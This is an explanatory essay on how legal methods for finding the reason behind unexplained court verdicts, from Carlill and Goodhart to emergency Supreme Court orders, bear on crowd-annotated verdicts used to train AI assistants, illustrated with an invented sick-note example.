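# Finding the operative reason behind verdicts that come without written opinions

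## What is missing when a verdict comes without an opinion?

A verdict is the recorded outcome of a case, such as guilty or not guilty, claim allowed or dismissed, response A or response B. Some decision-makers also publish a text explaining how they reached it, which lawyers call an opinion (English lawyers usually call it a judgment). Opinions matter a great deal in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges must take account of earlier decisions in similar disputes, called precedents. Juries don't write opinions, and neither do most of the crowd workers and annotators whom AI developers pay to choose between two chatbot answers or to mark which requests an assistant should refuse.

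Researchers have begun to treat crowd verdicts as precedents. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting questions that people might ask an AI system, together with the public's judgement of which answers are acceptable, so that the system can consult them when it gets a new question. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a related method, in which people or AI systems retrieve past decisions and pick out the ones that apply. Anyone using such a collection has to work out what an old verdict implies for a different case, and the outcome alone does not settle that. The same problem arises in courts. Reason-giving is a hallmark of judging, but Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any.

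### A case with an opinion

In the early 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a remedy against influenza. It promised £100 to anyone who used the ball three times daily for two weeks, as directed, and then caught the disease. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. According to Hodder Education's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co 1893*, Louisa Carlill used the ball for about two months and caught influenza. She sued the company for the reward and won. The company appealed, and in December 1892 three judges dismissed the appeal.

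The Court of Appeal's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* addresses the company's defences one at a time. The company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff", sales talk that nobody should take literally. Lord Justice Lindley rejected this because of the £1,000 deposit, which his two colleagues also relied on. The company also argued that Carlill had never told it she was accepting its offer. Lindley and Bowen conceded that people who accept an offer must ordinarily give notice. But Bowen reasoned that this requirement benefits the person making the offer, who can therefore waive it, and that someone who advertises a reward for doing a thing has waived it. The company objected that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Bowen replied that it had made an offer to the whole world but a contract only with those who met its conditions. He distinguished this from advertising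 books for sale or houses to let, which only invites people to negotiate.

Lawyers extract the ratio (short for *ratio decidendi*) from reasoning of this kind. The ratio is the reason on which the outcome depends, and later courts must follow it. In *Carlill* it is roughly that an advertiser who seriously promises a reward to anyone who does a stated thing owes it to whoever does that thing, even if that person gave no notice beforehand. Remarks on which the outcome does not depend are *obiter dicta*, things said in passing, and they do not bind later courts. In a well-known example, Bowen illustrated his argument with a lost dog, though no dog was at issue in the case. He observed that if he advertised a reward for the dog, nobody would expect the police to write to him accepting the proposal before they went looking.

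The advertisement set no limit on how long after using the ball a customer could fall ill and still claim, and the judges did not settle one. Lindley preferred to imply a limit of a reasonable time after use. Bowen thought the protection more probably lasted only while the customer went on using the ball. A. L. Smith declined to choose, "for no question arises thereon", because Carlill was still using hers when she fell ill. So a customer who stopped using the ball on Monday and caught influenza on Friday would have had one judge on his side, one probably against him and one uncommitted, although all three agreed that Carlill should win.

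Even in written opinions, judges very rarely identify the ratio of their own decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. When they do, later courts need not treat their wording as binding. Later readers construct the ratio from the judgment as a whole, and lawyers have devised tests for doing so. A later court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower ruling, even if its judges think the earlier court was wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Carbolic Smoke Ball* reproduces an 1892 report predicting that *Carlill* would be the leading authority on contracts by advertisement, and ICLR, which publishes law reports, lists the Court of Appeal as applying the case in 2016.

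### What an annotation record contains

The same encyclopedia entry divides a typical judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling on the question, and the result. Annotation projects generally keep the facts and the result. In a sense they also keep the question, since the instructions tell annotators what to decide.

Feng and colleagues define a complete entry in their repository as the case plus a judgement of which kinds of response are appropriate. A crowd worker sees a question and five possible responses, ranging from a content warning or a refusal to a specific answer with facts. The worker rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. The scheme collects something closer to reasons at an earlier stage, when 20 legal experts in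 six workshops named the dimensions that affected their own view of a case. For a mobile game company wanting a legal strategy, these included where the company operates, what data it gathers and whether minors play its games. But the experts' dimensions only list facts that could matter, and because the ratings come from the crowd, a reader of the finished entry cannot tell which of those facts influenced the raters.

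Preference datasets, which developers use to train chatbots on human choices, record even less. In their basic form, they contain only a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator chose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked readers' eyes as they compared responses, gives an example in which someone asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator chose the other, which contains the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The gaze data add to the label by showing that attention concentrated on this odd phrase, but they do not show whether the annotator chose the response because of the phrase or in spite of it.

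Vote counts provide a different kind of information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators judge each sample on a scale that separates "slightly better" from "better" and "much better". It kept the three votes that agreed most and dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart, because the task was probably too subjective or annotators had missed something important. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the cases in which an appeal court would have published a dissent.

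Some verdicts do come with reasons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required its 16 annotators to choose between two research reports and write one to three sentences giving the dominant reason for their choice. A majority vote among at least three annotators then set the label, and the dataset consists of triples (query, accepted report, rejected report) that omit the written reasons. OpenAI went further in a 2025 exercise, in which participants ranked four responses to a prompt, explained their choices and wrote their own rubrics. OpenAI's CoVal dataset likewise pairs prompts with crowd-written rubrics describing what participants wanted a model to do and avoid.

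### The sick note

The following example is invented, votes included. A 15-year-old asks an AI assistant to write a sick note to his school in a parent's name. Of 100 annotators, 82 decide that the assistant should decline and 18 that it should help. Several features of the case count for one outcome and against the other; writers on case-based reasoning call such features factors. Three favour declining:

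- D: the reader of the note is misled.
- M: the user is a minor.
- I: the note is written in another person's name.

Two favour helping:

- T: he really was ill.
- L: little is at stake.

Nobody wrote down why they voted as they did. Set against the five parts of a judgment, the record looks like this.

| Part of a judgment | *Carlill* | The sick note |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The advertisement, the deposit, the use of the ball, the influenza | The boy's request and its circumstances |
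| Question | Does the company owe the reward? | Should the assistant write the note? |
| Reasoning | Answers to each of the company's defences | None |
| Ruling | Meeting an advertised condition makes a contract, without prior notice | None |
| Result | Carlill wins, 3–0 | Decline, 82–18 |

The most obvious thing missing is any indication of which facts mattered. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), which compares judging with training AI models, describes the fact sections of opinions as a reservoir of context from which judges pick out what was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Without that selection, all the facts look equally important. The opinions in *Carlill* make clear that the deposit mattered to the argument and the newspaper's name did not. The sick-note record shows only that there was a minor, a misled school and a borrowed signature, any of which might have been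 enough to decide the vote.

The reader also cannot tell what the winning considerations outweighed. The opinion in *Carlill* shows that the nature of a reward offer outweighed the ordinary rule about notice. In the sick-note case, it is unclear whether the 82 considered the boy's real illness and found it insufficient, or did not consider it. The size of the majority does not help much, because it counts how many people chose one side, not how strongly each of them favored it. All 82 might have thought it a close call. A graded scale like the one in HelpSteer3 would give some indication of how close the call was, but it measures the strength of the overall preference, not the weight of each factor.

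A verdict without an opinion also leaves unclear how general the rule is. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside, and whose manufacturer was held responsible. The ginger beer can be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if made carelessly. Each description gives a wider rule than the one before, and the court's reasoning is the main basis for choosing among them. Similarly, the boy's note can be described as a letter to a school, a letter to an institution, or a text in someone else's name, and nothing in the record favours any of these.

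A single sentence of explanation would have supplied much of what is missing. Suppose the 82 had signed this statement: "The assistant should decline because the school would believe a parent had written to it, and the boy's illness does not change that." D would then be the deciding factor and would outweigh T, and the user's age would be irrelevant. If they had written instead that a child should not handle his own school absences without a parent, the same 82 votes would support a quite different rule.

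### Three things called "the reason"

"The reason" behind the 82 votes can mean what caused the verdict, what would justify it, or what the people who gave it commit themselves to in later cases. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

Philosophers distinguish the causes of an action from its justifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a good reason for it. The entry also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone.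 Annotators' verdicts can easily have reasons of this kind, as when an annotator clicks "decline" out of fatigue or because the button was nearer. Another annotator may skim the sick-note case, miss that the boy was ill and vote against helping a truant, so that the vote rests on something that isn't in the case. There may also be an excellent justification for declining that none of the 82 thought of.

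The commitment made in an opinion is the court's more than the judge's. The legal scholar Sherwin writes that when modern judges explain their decisions, they sometimes announce rules outright and sometimes state principles or reasons from which future outcomes can be deduced, and that either way they are making general rules for the future. Their private motives are irrelevant. Lindley ended his opinion in *Carlill* by remarking that if the company had been so unwary as to expose itself to many lawsuits, "so much the worse for them". He may have disliked the company, but no later court would owe that dislike any deference, because he did not offer it as a ground of the decision.

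An opinion combines these three, though imperfectly. The judges present one line of reasoning as what persuaded them, what makes the result right, and what they will stand by. Without an opinion, each has to be looked for separately. The cause of the 82 votes is a fact about 82 people, which is hard to discover but can in principle be investigated. Anyone with a good argument can offer a justification, whether or not they took part in the vote.

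The commitment is a harder problem, because there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people do not normally treat their own earlier decisions as binding, and that they reconsider a decision if they come to doubt it. An annotator who votes "decline" on one case has promised nothing about later cases. For the verdict to work as a precedent, later users must therefore attribute a reason to it, which they then use as a court uses the ratio. They could choose badly, because even a sound reason, if none of the 82 had it in mind, would lend the group's authority to a rule that someone else wrote.

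The sick note raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can find out which of D, M and I decided the matter, from the votes, from further votes on altered facts or from the annotators themselves. The second is whether a statement of values can replace the missing reason. Some researchers ask participants to describe what they care about in a situation and record which descriptions others judge wiser, in a structure known as a moral graph. This method might attach a text about honesty to the boy's request, but it is not obvious that the text could stand in for a reason the 82 never gave. The third question is how far the verdict extends. If the boy's mother had dictated the note and asked him to have it typed up, the school would not be misled in any way that matters, but he would still be 15 and the note would still carry her name. Whether the 82 votes count against helping him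 then depends on which reason is attributed to the first verdict.

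## How do lawyers find the reason for a decision, even when the court gave none?

Lawyers often have to work out what an old case stands for when the judges explained their decision badly, gave several reasons or gave none. They faced this problem long before anyone annotated chatbot answers. Their best-known methods assume a written opinion, so courts have had to adapt them or do without them when dealing with one-line appeal rulings, jury acquittals and emergency orders.

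### Wambaugh's inversion test

Eugene Wambaugh taught at Harvard Law School, and his book *The Study of Cases* (1894) showed students how to tell what a reported case is authority for. His test has four steps:

1. State carefully the proposition of law that the case is supposed to establish.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Suppose that the judges had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind. Ask whether they could still have reached the same decision.
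4. If they could, the case is not a precedent for the original proposition, however sound that proposition may be. If they could not, the case is a precedent for it, and possibly for other propositions too.

In *Carlill*, one candidate is that a person can claim an advertised reward without first telling the advertiser that she accepts the offer. Louisa Carlill had told the company nothing, so judges who believed the reverse, that she had to notify it first, would have ruled against her. The case is therefore a precedent for the original proposition. Another candidate is Lord Justice Lindley's suggestion that the promise lasted for a reasonable time after use. Carlill would still have won if the judges had thought the opposite, so the suggestion is a remark in passing.

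The test works less well when the doubt is about how wide a rule is. Suppose the candidate is "anyone who makes an offer may dispense with notice of acceptance". If a reader reverses this to "nobody may", Carlill loses and the proposition passes. If a reader reverses it to "not everybody may", advertisers might still be among those who may, so Carlill can still win and the proposition fails. Wambaugh's instruction to insert a reversing word does not settle which reversal to use. Under the test, a case also has no ratio when either of two grounds would have been enough, since if one were reversed, the other would still support the decision.

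The four steps don't strictly require an opinion, since a reader can ask of any verdict what the judges could have decided if they had believed something different. But the answer depends on what else the judges believed, and readers normally learn that from the opinion. In *Carlill*, readers know that the judges had already rejected the company's other defences, so nothing else would have decided the case for or against it, but the sick-note record contains no such information about the 82.

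### Goodhart's material facts

In *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930), the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart argued instead that the principle of a case consists of the facts the judge treated as material, together with the decision the judge based on them. He thought it a mistake to look for the ratio in the judge's reasons, because courts often keep following a decision after lawyers have concluded that its reasoning was poor. He also thought it a mistake to rely on the rule as the judge phrased it, because judges phrase rules too widely or too narrowly, and some state no rule at all.

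Goodhart gave as much weight to the facts a judge leaves out as to those a judge relies on. Removing a fact from the list of material facts widens the rule, as in one of his examples, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir on his land. They carelessly failed to block some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through into a neighbour's mine. The judges held the mill owner liable without relying on the contractors' carelessness. If carelessness had been material, the case would have established only that a landowner is liable for the negligence of people he hires. Because the judges left it out, the case established the much stricter rule that a person who stores water in this way is liable for its escape even if he was not negligent.

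So that readers could tell which facts a judge treated as material, Goodhart gave a set of working rules:

- Facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge says that they matter.
- If the judge calls a fact material or immaterial, that is conclusive.
- The reader must take the facts as the opinion states them, even if the trial record contradicts it.
- If a fact appears in the record and not in the opinion, the reader should presume that the judge thought it immaterial, unless there is evidence of an oversight.
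- If the opinion does not separate material facts from immaterial ones, all the facts that it sets out are material.
- A conclusion that the judge draws from hypothetical facts, such as Lord Justice Bowen's lost dog, is a dictum.

He also had a rule for a case with no opinion, which was that the reader must treat every fact in the record as material, except facts of person, time, place, kind and amount. The reversal makes sense because an omission is informative only if the judge was choosing which facts to include. If a judge spends three pages describing a dispute and never mentions the weather, that is some evidence that the weather did not matter, but there is no such evidence when the judge writes nothing.

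Under this rule a silent decision can be a precedent, but only a very narrow one. Applied to the sick note, it yields something like "when a pupil who really was ill asks for a note to his school in a parent's name, and the school will be misled, the assistant should decline". The verdict does not govern a later request that lacks any one of these facts. It does not cover an adult who wants a similar note for his employer, or a pupil who was never ill, even though that pupil has a weaker claim to help than the boy did. This is odd, because the boy's illness counted in his favour, yet the rule treats it as if it had helped to produce the refusal.

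The exception for person, time, place, kind and amount causes a further difficulty. Read strictly, it covers both the boy's age, a fact of person, and the small stakes, a fact of amount. A reader who applied it mechanically would discard both facts without any evidence that the annotators had. Goodhart's exception is a generalisation about courts, where it works reasonably well because most disputes about contracts and accidents come out the same way whoever the parties are. Annotators deciding how a chatbot should treat a 15-year-old may well have cared about his age more than anything else.

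### Objections to Goodhart

J. L. Montrose and A. W. B. Simpson debated these questions in the *Modern Law Review* in the late 1950s. Montrose pointed out that lawyers use "ratio decidendi" to mean either the rule the judge gave as the basis of the decision or the rule for which the case is binding authority. Simpson (1958), in *The Ratio Decidendi of a Case*, replied to Montrose's charge that he had confused the two. On Montrose's view, a lawyer who keeps them apart can accept one and discard the other, for example by saying that the judge rested the case on one rule but that the case binds later courts to a narrower one.

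Montrose preferred the first sense. He thought the second encourages lawyers to assume that every case must be binding authority for some rule, when there may be no such rule. His warning applies especially to a verdict without an opinion. Nobody put forward a rule, so the case has no ratio in the first sense. It can have one only in the second sense, and readers who look for it have already assumed that it exists.

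Simpson's side of the argument raises the problem that a fact is material only in relation to some rule. The £1,000 deposit was material in *Carlill* because the judges were applying the rule that a promise binds only if the person who makes it appears to mean it. Under a rule that every printed promise binds, the deposit would have been irrelevant. So a reader cannot first collect the material facts and then build the rule from them, because choosing the facts already involves choosing a rule. Goodhart's partial answer was that the reader should rely on the judge's own treatment of the facts instead of choosing among them, but this is possible only if the judge wrote something.

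The legal scholar Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far, but he finds its key words, "material" and "facts", ambiguous. "Facts" could mean classes of facts, such as "a manufacturer sells a product", from which a later court deduces an answer. Lücke thinks it should mean the actual facts of the precedent, which a later court compares with its own case by analogy. "Material" could mean important for laying down a rule, but he thinks it should mean important for justifying the decision. His version drops the idea that a single case provides a ready-made rule for later courts. It still assumes that someone has justified the decision, and a bare verdict contains neither a justification nor a rule.

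Julius Stone, a legal philosopher who taught in Sydney, made the most damaging criticism in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959). Goodhart wrote as if each fact had only one description. Stone used *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer, to show that a reader can describe many of the facts, not only the drink, more or less generally. The harmful thing could be a dead snail, any snail, any noxious foreign body, or any noxious element. The defendant could be a manufacturer who distributed goods nationally, any manufacturer, or anyone who works on an object for reward. The injured person could be a Scottish widow, a woman, an adult, or a human being.

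If the harmful thing can be described in four ways, the drink in four and the defendant in three, there are already 48 possible rules, all consistent with the facts and the result. Knowing which facts are material reduces the number of things to describe, but it does not settle how generally to describe them. Stone concluded that a single case usually has no one ratio for a reader to find. Later judges choose a level of generality when a new dispute requires it.

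The history of *Donoghue* supports him. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), a man caught a serious skin disease from woollen underwear that contained leftover chemicals. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, held the manufacturer liable and saw no logical difference between a harmful thing that a person swallows and one they wear. Until then, a lawyer could reasonably have said that *Donoghue* covered only food and drink. The opinions in *Donoghue* allowed either reading, partly because Lord Atkin's speech contains both a narrow rule and a much broader one. The narrow rule is about manufacturers whose products reach the consumer without any real chance of inspection on the way. The broader rule is about the care that people owe to anyone their acts are likely to affect.

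Still, even when an opinion leaves a range of possible reasons, it rules out many others. Lord Atkin's opinion, for example, rules out a ratio limited to snails or widows. Stone's argument shows that an opinion seldom fixes the ratio exactly, so the difference between reasoned and unreasoned decisions is one of degree.

### Appeals decided in one line

The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and when it declines one it expresses no view on who was right. But until 1988 many losing parties had a right to appeal to it, and a few still do, mostly in disputes about electoral districts. The Court could not give every such appeal a full hearing, so it disposed of many of them in one line, either affirming the judgment or dismissing the appeal because it raised no substantial question of federal law. Lower courts then had to decide whether these one-line rulings bound them.

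In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975) the Supreme Court held that lower courts are bound when it dismisses an appeal for want of a substantial federal question, even without a written opinion. Police had seized four copies of the film *Deep Throat* from a cinema in Buena Park, California, and a federal district court struck down the state's obscenity law. The Supreme Court had recently dismissed another appeal challenging the same law on that ground, but the district court thought it could disregard the dismissal. Justice White wrote that the dismissal was a decision on the merits, because the Court had been obliged to decide the appeal, and that lower courts must follow such decisions until the justices indicate otherwise. He added in a footnote that working out the reach and content of a summary ruling could itself be a question of real substance.

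In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), Bruce Bradley, who wanted to run for the Senate as an independent, challenged Maryland's filing deadline. The state required independent candidates to collect signatures from 3% of registered voters and file them 70 days before the party primaries. A district court ruled for him, largely because the Supreme Court had recently affirmed, without an opinion, a judgment striking down an early deadline in Pennsylvania. The lower court in the Pennsylvania case had written an opinion, and the Maryland judges treated its reasoning as if the Supreme Court had adopted it.

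The justices rejected this because an affirmance approves only the judgment, so "the rationale of the affirmance may not be gleaned solely from the opinion below". A summary ruling does reject the specific challenges in the losing party's papers, and it prevents lower courts from reaching the opposite conclusion on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided". Pennsylvania had given candidates only 21 days to gather signatures, whereas Maryland set no such limit. The Supreme Court might have affirmed the Pennsylvania ruling because of the early deadline combined with the short collection period, without deciding that an early deadline was unlawful by itself. The district court therefore had to examine Maryland's law afresh.

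That phrase sets two limits. "Presented" limits the reader to arguments that someone actually made, which can be found in the parties' filings. "Necessarily decided" limits the reader further, to points the justices had to accept to reach the result. This second limit is close to Wambaugh's test. If the justices could have affirmed while believing that early deadlines are generally lawful, the affirmance is not authority for the claim that they aren't.

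When a court gives no reasons, later judges can work out what its ruling covers by comparing the questions raised in each case. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed, in a single sentence, an appeal by two men whom Minnesota had refused a marriage licence (*Baker v. Nelson*). Forty years later, lower courts still disagreed about what that sentence covered. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that *Baker* did not control a challenge to a federal law defining marriage, because whether a state may restrict marriage is a different question from whether Congress may ignore marriages that a state allows. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that *Baker* did control challenges to state bans. The Supreme Court overruled *Baker* in 2015 with a full opinion.

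### Acquittals

American juries in criminal cases generally return only "guilty" or "not guilty", and they deliberate in secret. The reason for an acquittal can still matter, because the Constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same offence includes a rule now called issue preclusion. If a jury has decided a question of fact in the defendant's favour, prosecutors may not ask another jury to decide it differently, even on a different charge. A court applying the rule therefore has to know what the first jury decided.

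The leading case is *Ashe v. Swenson* (1970). In January 1960 three or four masked men robbed six people who were playing poker in a basement in Missouri. The state first tried Bob Ashe for robbing one of the players, Donald Knight. The evidence of a robbery was overwhelming, and the defence did not seriously dispute it, but the evidence that Ashe had been there was weak. The judge told the jurors that if Ashe was one of the robbers he was guilty, even if he had not personally taken Knight's money. They found him not guilty. Six weeks later the state tried him for robbing another player, with mostly the same witnesses, some of whom now identified him more confidently, and the second jury convicted him.

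The Supreme Court threw out Ashe's conviction. Justice Stewart wrote that a court should examine the record of the first trial, including the charges, the evidence and the judge's instructions, and ask whether a rational jury could have based its verdict on anything other than the point the defendant wants to treat as settled. In Ashe's case, nobody disputed that the robbery happened, and under the judge's instructions it did not matter who took what from whom. The only question in dispute was whether Ashe was one of the robbers, so the first jury must have found that the state had not proved he was.

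The reason for an acquittal is harder to find than the reason for a conviction, because jurors can convict only if the state has proved every element of the crime, but they can acquit if they doubt just one. An acquittal could therefore rest on any element in dispute, and lawyers can tell which one only when the record rules out the others. The record did not do so in *Dowling v. United States* (1990). A jury had acquitted Reuben Dowling of charges arising from a break-in at a woman's home, and he argued that the jury had found he was not the intruder. The Supreme Court held that he had to demonstrate this and had failed to, since the jurors could have accepted that he was there but doubted that anyone had tried to commit a robbery.

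*Yeager v. United States* (2009) involved a more complicated record. Prosecutors charged Scott Yeager, an executive in the energy company Enron's broadband business, with fraud, insider trading, and other crimes. The jury acquitted him of fraud but could not agree on insider trading. Yeager argued that the jurors must have acquitted him of fraud because they found that he had no inside information, so prosecutors could not retry him for trading on it. The appeals court accepted that the acquittals alone would support this inference, but it thought the deadlock undermined it, because a rational jury that had made such a finding would also have acquitted him of insider trading.

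The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that courts should not consider the deadlock in the analysis. "A jury speaks only through its verdict", Justice Stevens wrote, and a jury that fails to agree has decided nothing. Jurors may deadlock because they disagree sharply, are confused or are exhausted after a long trial, and a court could only guess which. The Court sent the case back without deciding what the acquittals had established.

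The method assumes that jurors acted rationally and consistently, and courts abandon it when the verdicts show otherwise. In *Bravo-Fernandez v. United States* (2016), a jury had convicted two men of bribery but acquitted them of closely related charges, and no consistent view of the evidence could explain both verdicts. An appeals court overturned the convictions because of an error in the jury instructions. The men then argued that the acquittals settled the bribery question in their favour. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because when a jury contradicts itself, no one can tell which verdict reflects what it found.

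### Unexplained emergency orders

Whether an unexplained decision binds anyone has been one of the most contentious questions in American law since 2025. A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court for a stay, an order that suspends the ruling while appeals continue. The justices act on such requests quickly and often give no reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* describes these orders as temporary in theory, lasting only until the courts can fully consider the merits. According to a ProPublica analysis republished in July 2026 on Techdirt's *emergency docket* page, in the term that ended in October 2025 the Court for the first time decided more cases on such requests than after argument in open court.

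In May 2025 the Supreme Court issued a stay in *Trump v. Wilcox* that let the President dismiss members of two independent federal agencies, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for cause. A judge in Maryland later ordered the government to let three dismissed members of another agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, return to work. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) the majority stayed that order too, holding that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the matter. Interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits", it wrote, but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

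Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Boyle*, counted one sentence in *Wilcox* that hinted at how the Court would rule on the merits and two about which side would suffer more harm in the meantime. The majority in *Boyle* relied on the point about harm, repeating its judgment that the government risks more when a removed officer keeps exercising executive power than a wrongly removed officer risks by losing her duties. It added that the safety commission exercises executive power in a similar way and that the case did not differ "in any pertinent respect". Kagan complained that the majority had ignored the sentence about the merits and was "layering nothing on nothing", with one thinly reasoned order resting on another.

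Vladeck's *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents* describes a purer example from the pandemic. In February 2021 the Supreme Court blocked California's limits on indoor worship in an order, *South Bay II*, that had no majority reasoning. Three of the justices who supported at least some relief wrote separately, largely on different points. Soon afterwards the Court reversed a ruling on a different county's restrictions because *South Bay II* had "clearly dictated" the outcome, but it did not explain how.

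Vladeck, a law professor who writes a newsletter about the Court, argues that lower courts cannot tell which cases are "like" an unexplained one. Suppose the justices stay a ruling against a cut in government funding. If they thought the cut was lawful, the stay counts against everyone who challenges a similar cut. But they may have thought only that these particular plaintiffs had no right to sue, in which case different plaintiffs can bring a new case. He notes that the trial and appeal judges in *Boyle* considered *Wilcox* and distinguished it on grounds he finds plausible. In his view the Court should either explain its orders or accept that they have no effect on other cases. Some judges have acted on a similar view. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Judge Tanya Chutkan declined to extend the Court's order on speedy deportations to another case because the justices had explained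 too little for her to know whether the same framework applied.

The reason for a decision can be hard to pin down even when the court gives a short explanation, as the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) shows. A district judge had set aside both the agency's guidance on which research it would stop funding and the cancellation of particular grants. In an April 2025 order, *Department of Education v. California*, the Court had briefly reasoned that claims to enforce an obligation to pay grant money probably belong in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. The justices now split three ways over how far that reasoning went. Four would have stayed the whole judgment. Four, led by Chief Justice Roberts, would have stayed none of it, and he thought the ruling against the guidance distinguished the case from *California*. Justice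 Barrett cast the deciding vote, and she alone thought that *California* covered the cancelled grants but not the guidance.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that lower judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. He argued that the ratio of a decision carries weight in later cases whatever the stage of the litigation, and that the reasoning in *California* was clear. Justice Jackson replied that "a half paragraph of reasoning", which the Court issued without full briefing or argument, now governed a whole class of disputes about grants. They were arguing about a reason the Court had stated, so Gorsuch's point about the ratio doesn't help with an order that states none.

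McFadden and Kapoor (2026), a federal district judge and a Justice Department official, provide a more careful defence in *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*. They sort emergency decisions into three groups. When the Court grants relief with a majority opinion, the opinion binds lower courts. When it grants relief without one, the order resembles a summary affirmance and is precedent only for the findings the Court must have made to grant relief. Unexplained refusals generally carry no precedential weight. McFadden and Kapoor are responding to Bert Huang, a law professor who argues that an emergency ruling decides nothing more than a "temporary, revisable guess" about the future state of the law. Their answer rests mainly on practice. The Court has cited its emergency opinions as "our precedent" in fully argued cases, and outside death-penalty cases its stays have predicted the final outcome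 almost every time. That record is good evidence that an order predicts the result, but weaker evidence that a lower judge can identify the reason for it.

The standard for a stay helps explain their three groups. As Justice Jackson described it in the National Institutes of Health case, the applicant must make a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal, that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and that the balance of interests favours a stay. If the justices apply this standard, a grant implies that the applicant satisfied every part, much as a conviction implies that the jury found every element. A refusal, like an acquittal, implies only that at least one part was not satisfied. But Vladeck's objection still holds, because an applicant can be likely to win for several reasons. Its policy may be lawful, the plaintiffs may be unable to sue, or they may have sued in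 the wrong court. An unexplained grant implies that the majority accepted at least one of these reasons, but does not show which. Vladeck also doubts that the justices still apply the traditional standard in these cases, and if he is right, even the limited inference is unsafe.

The Trump administration has taken a broader position than McFadden and Kapoor. *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants* (Howe, 2025) quotes the Solicitor General's argument, made the day after *Boyle*, that emergency orders control whenever lower courts face "materially identical" requests. A judge needs to know the reason for the earlier order to tell whether two requests are materially identical, just as a reader of Goodhart needs a rule to tell which facts are material.

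In 2026 the Supreme Court settled some of the underlying disputes, but not how to find the reason for an unexplained decision. On 27 April it reversed a judgment about Texas's congressional map in a single sentence, "for the reasons set forth" in its own interim order of the previous December (*Order List*, 2026). Three justices dissented from this final ruling, whose only reasoning was the five paragraphs of the interim order. Vladeck, in *223. The Revealing Summary Reversal in LULAC*, called this a procedural anomaly and an answer to those who still describe such orders as interim. On 29 June the Court decided the question behind *Wilcox* and *Boyle* in a reasoned opinion, so judges who hear cases about dismissed commissioners now have a stated reason to work from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026),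 six justices held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, and they overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections.

In other cases, lawyers still have to guess. In late September 2026 the Court allowed the government to resume deporting people to countries other than their own. It gave no explanation, though it agreed to hear the case in full. Vladeck, in *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About “D.V.D. III”*, remarked that the justices had until then seemed to be adopting a norm of writing something. IBTimes UK's *US Supreme Court Hands Trump Immigration Win* (2026) reports that on 27 October they refused, in one sentence, to revive a regulation that let immigration judges set cases aside. The government had argued that the applicants had no standing to contest the judgment and faced no immediate harm. Either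 point would have justified a refusal, and the order did not decide whether the regulation was lawful.

### Applying the rule to the sick note

*Mandel*, *Ashe*, and McFadden and Kapoor's account of unexplained stays share the rule that a reader may infer from a silent decision only what the decision-makers had to accept to reach it, given the questions before them. Courts can apply this rule because litigation leaves a record, separate from the reasons, that helps eliminate explanations. The parties' filings state their claims, their lawyers contest some points and concede others, and the judge tells jurors what they must find before they may convict. Ashe won because his lawyers had not seriously contested the robbery and because the judge's instructions ruled out any dispute about who had robbed whom.

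The sick-note record contains nothing similar. Nobody argued for or against the boy, so nobody conceded anything. The annotators had to decide whether the assistant should write the note, but no instruction listed what they had to find before voting to decline. A rational annotator could have voted to decline because of D, M or I alone. Under the standard in *Ashe*, therefore, the verdict establishes none of the three.

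We can infer a little from the verdict about the considerations that lost. If the 82 took in all the facts, they cannot have thought that the boy's illness and the low stakes were together enough to justify helping him. Even this inference relies on the presumption courts make about jurors, that they paid attention to the evidence and followed their instructions. That presumption is harder to justify for annotators, who may spend a minute alone on a case, than for jurors, who hear it for days and must then discuss it with one another.

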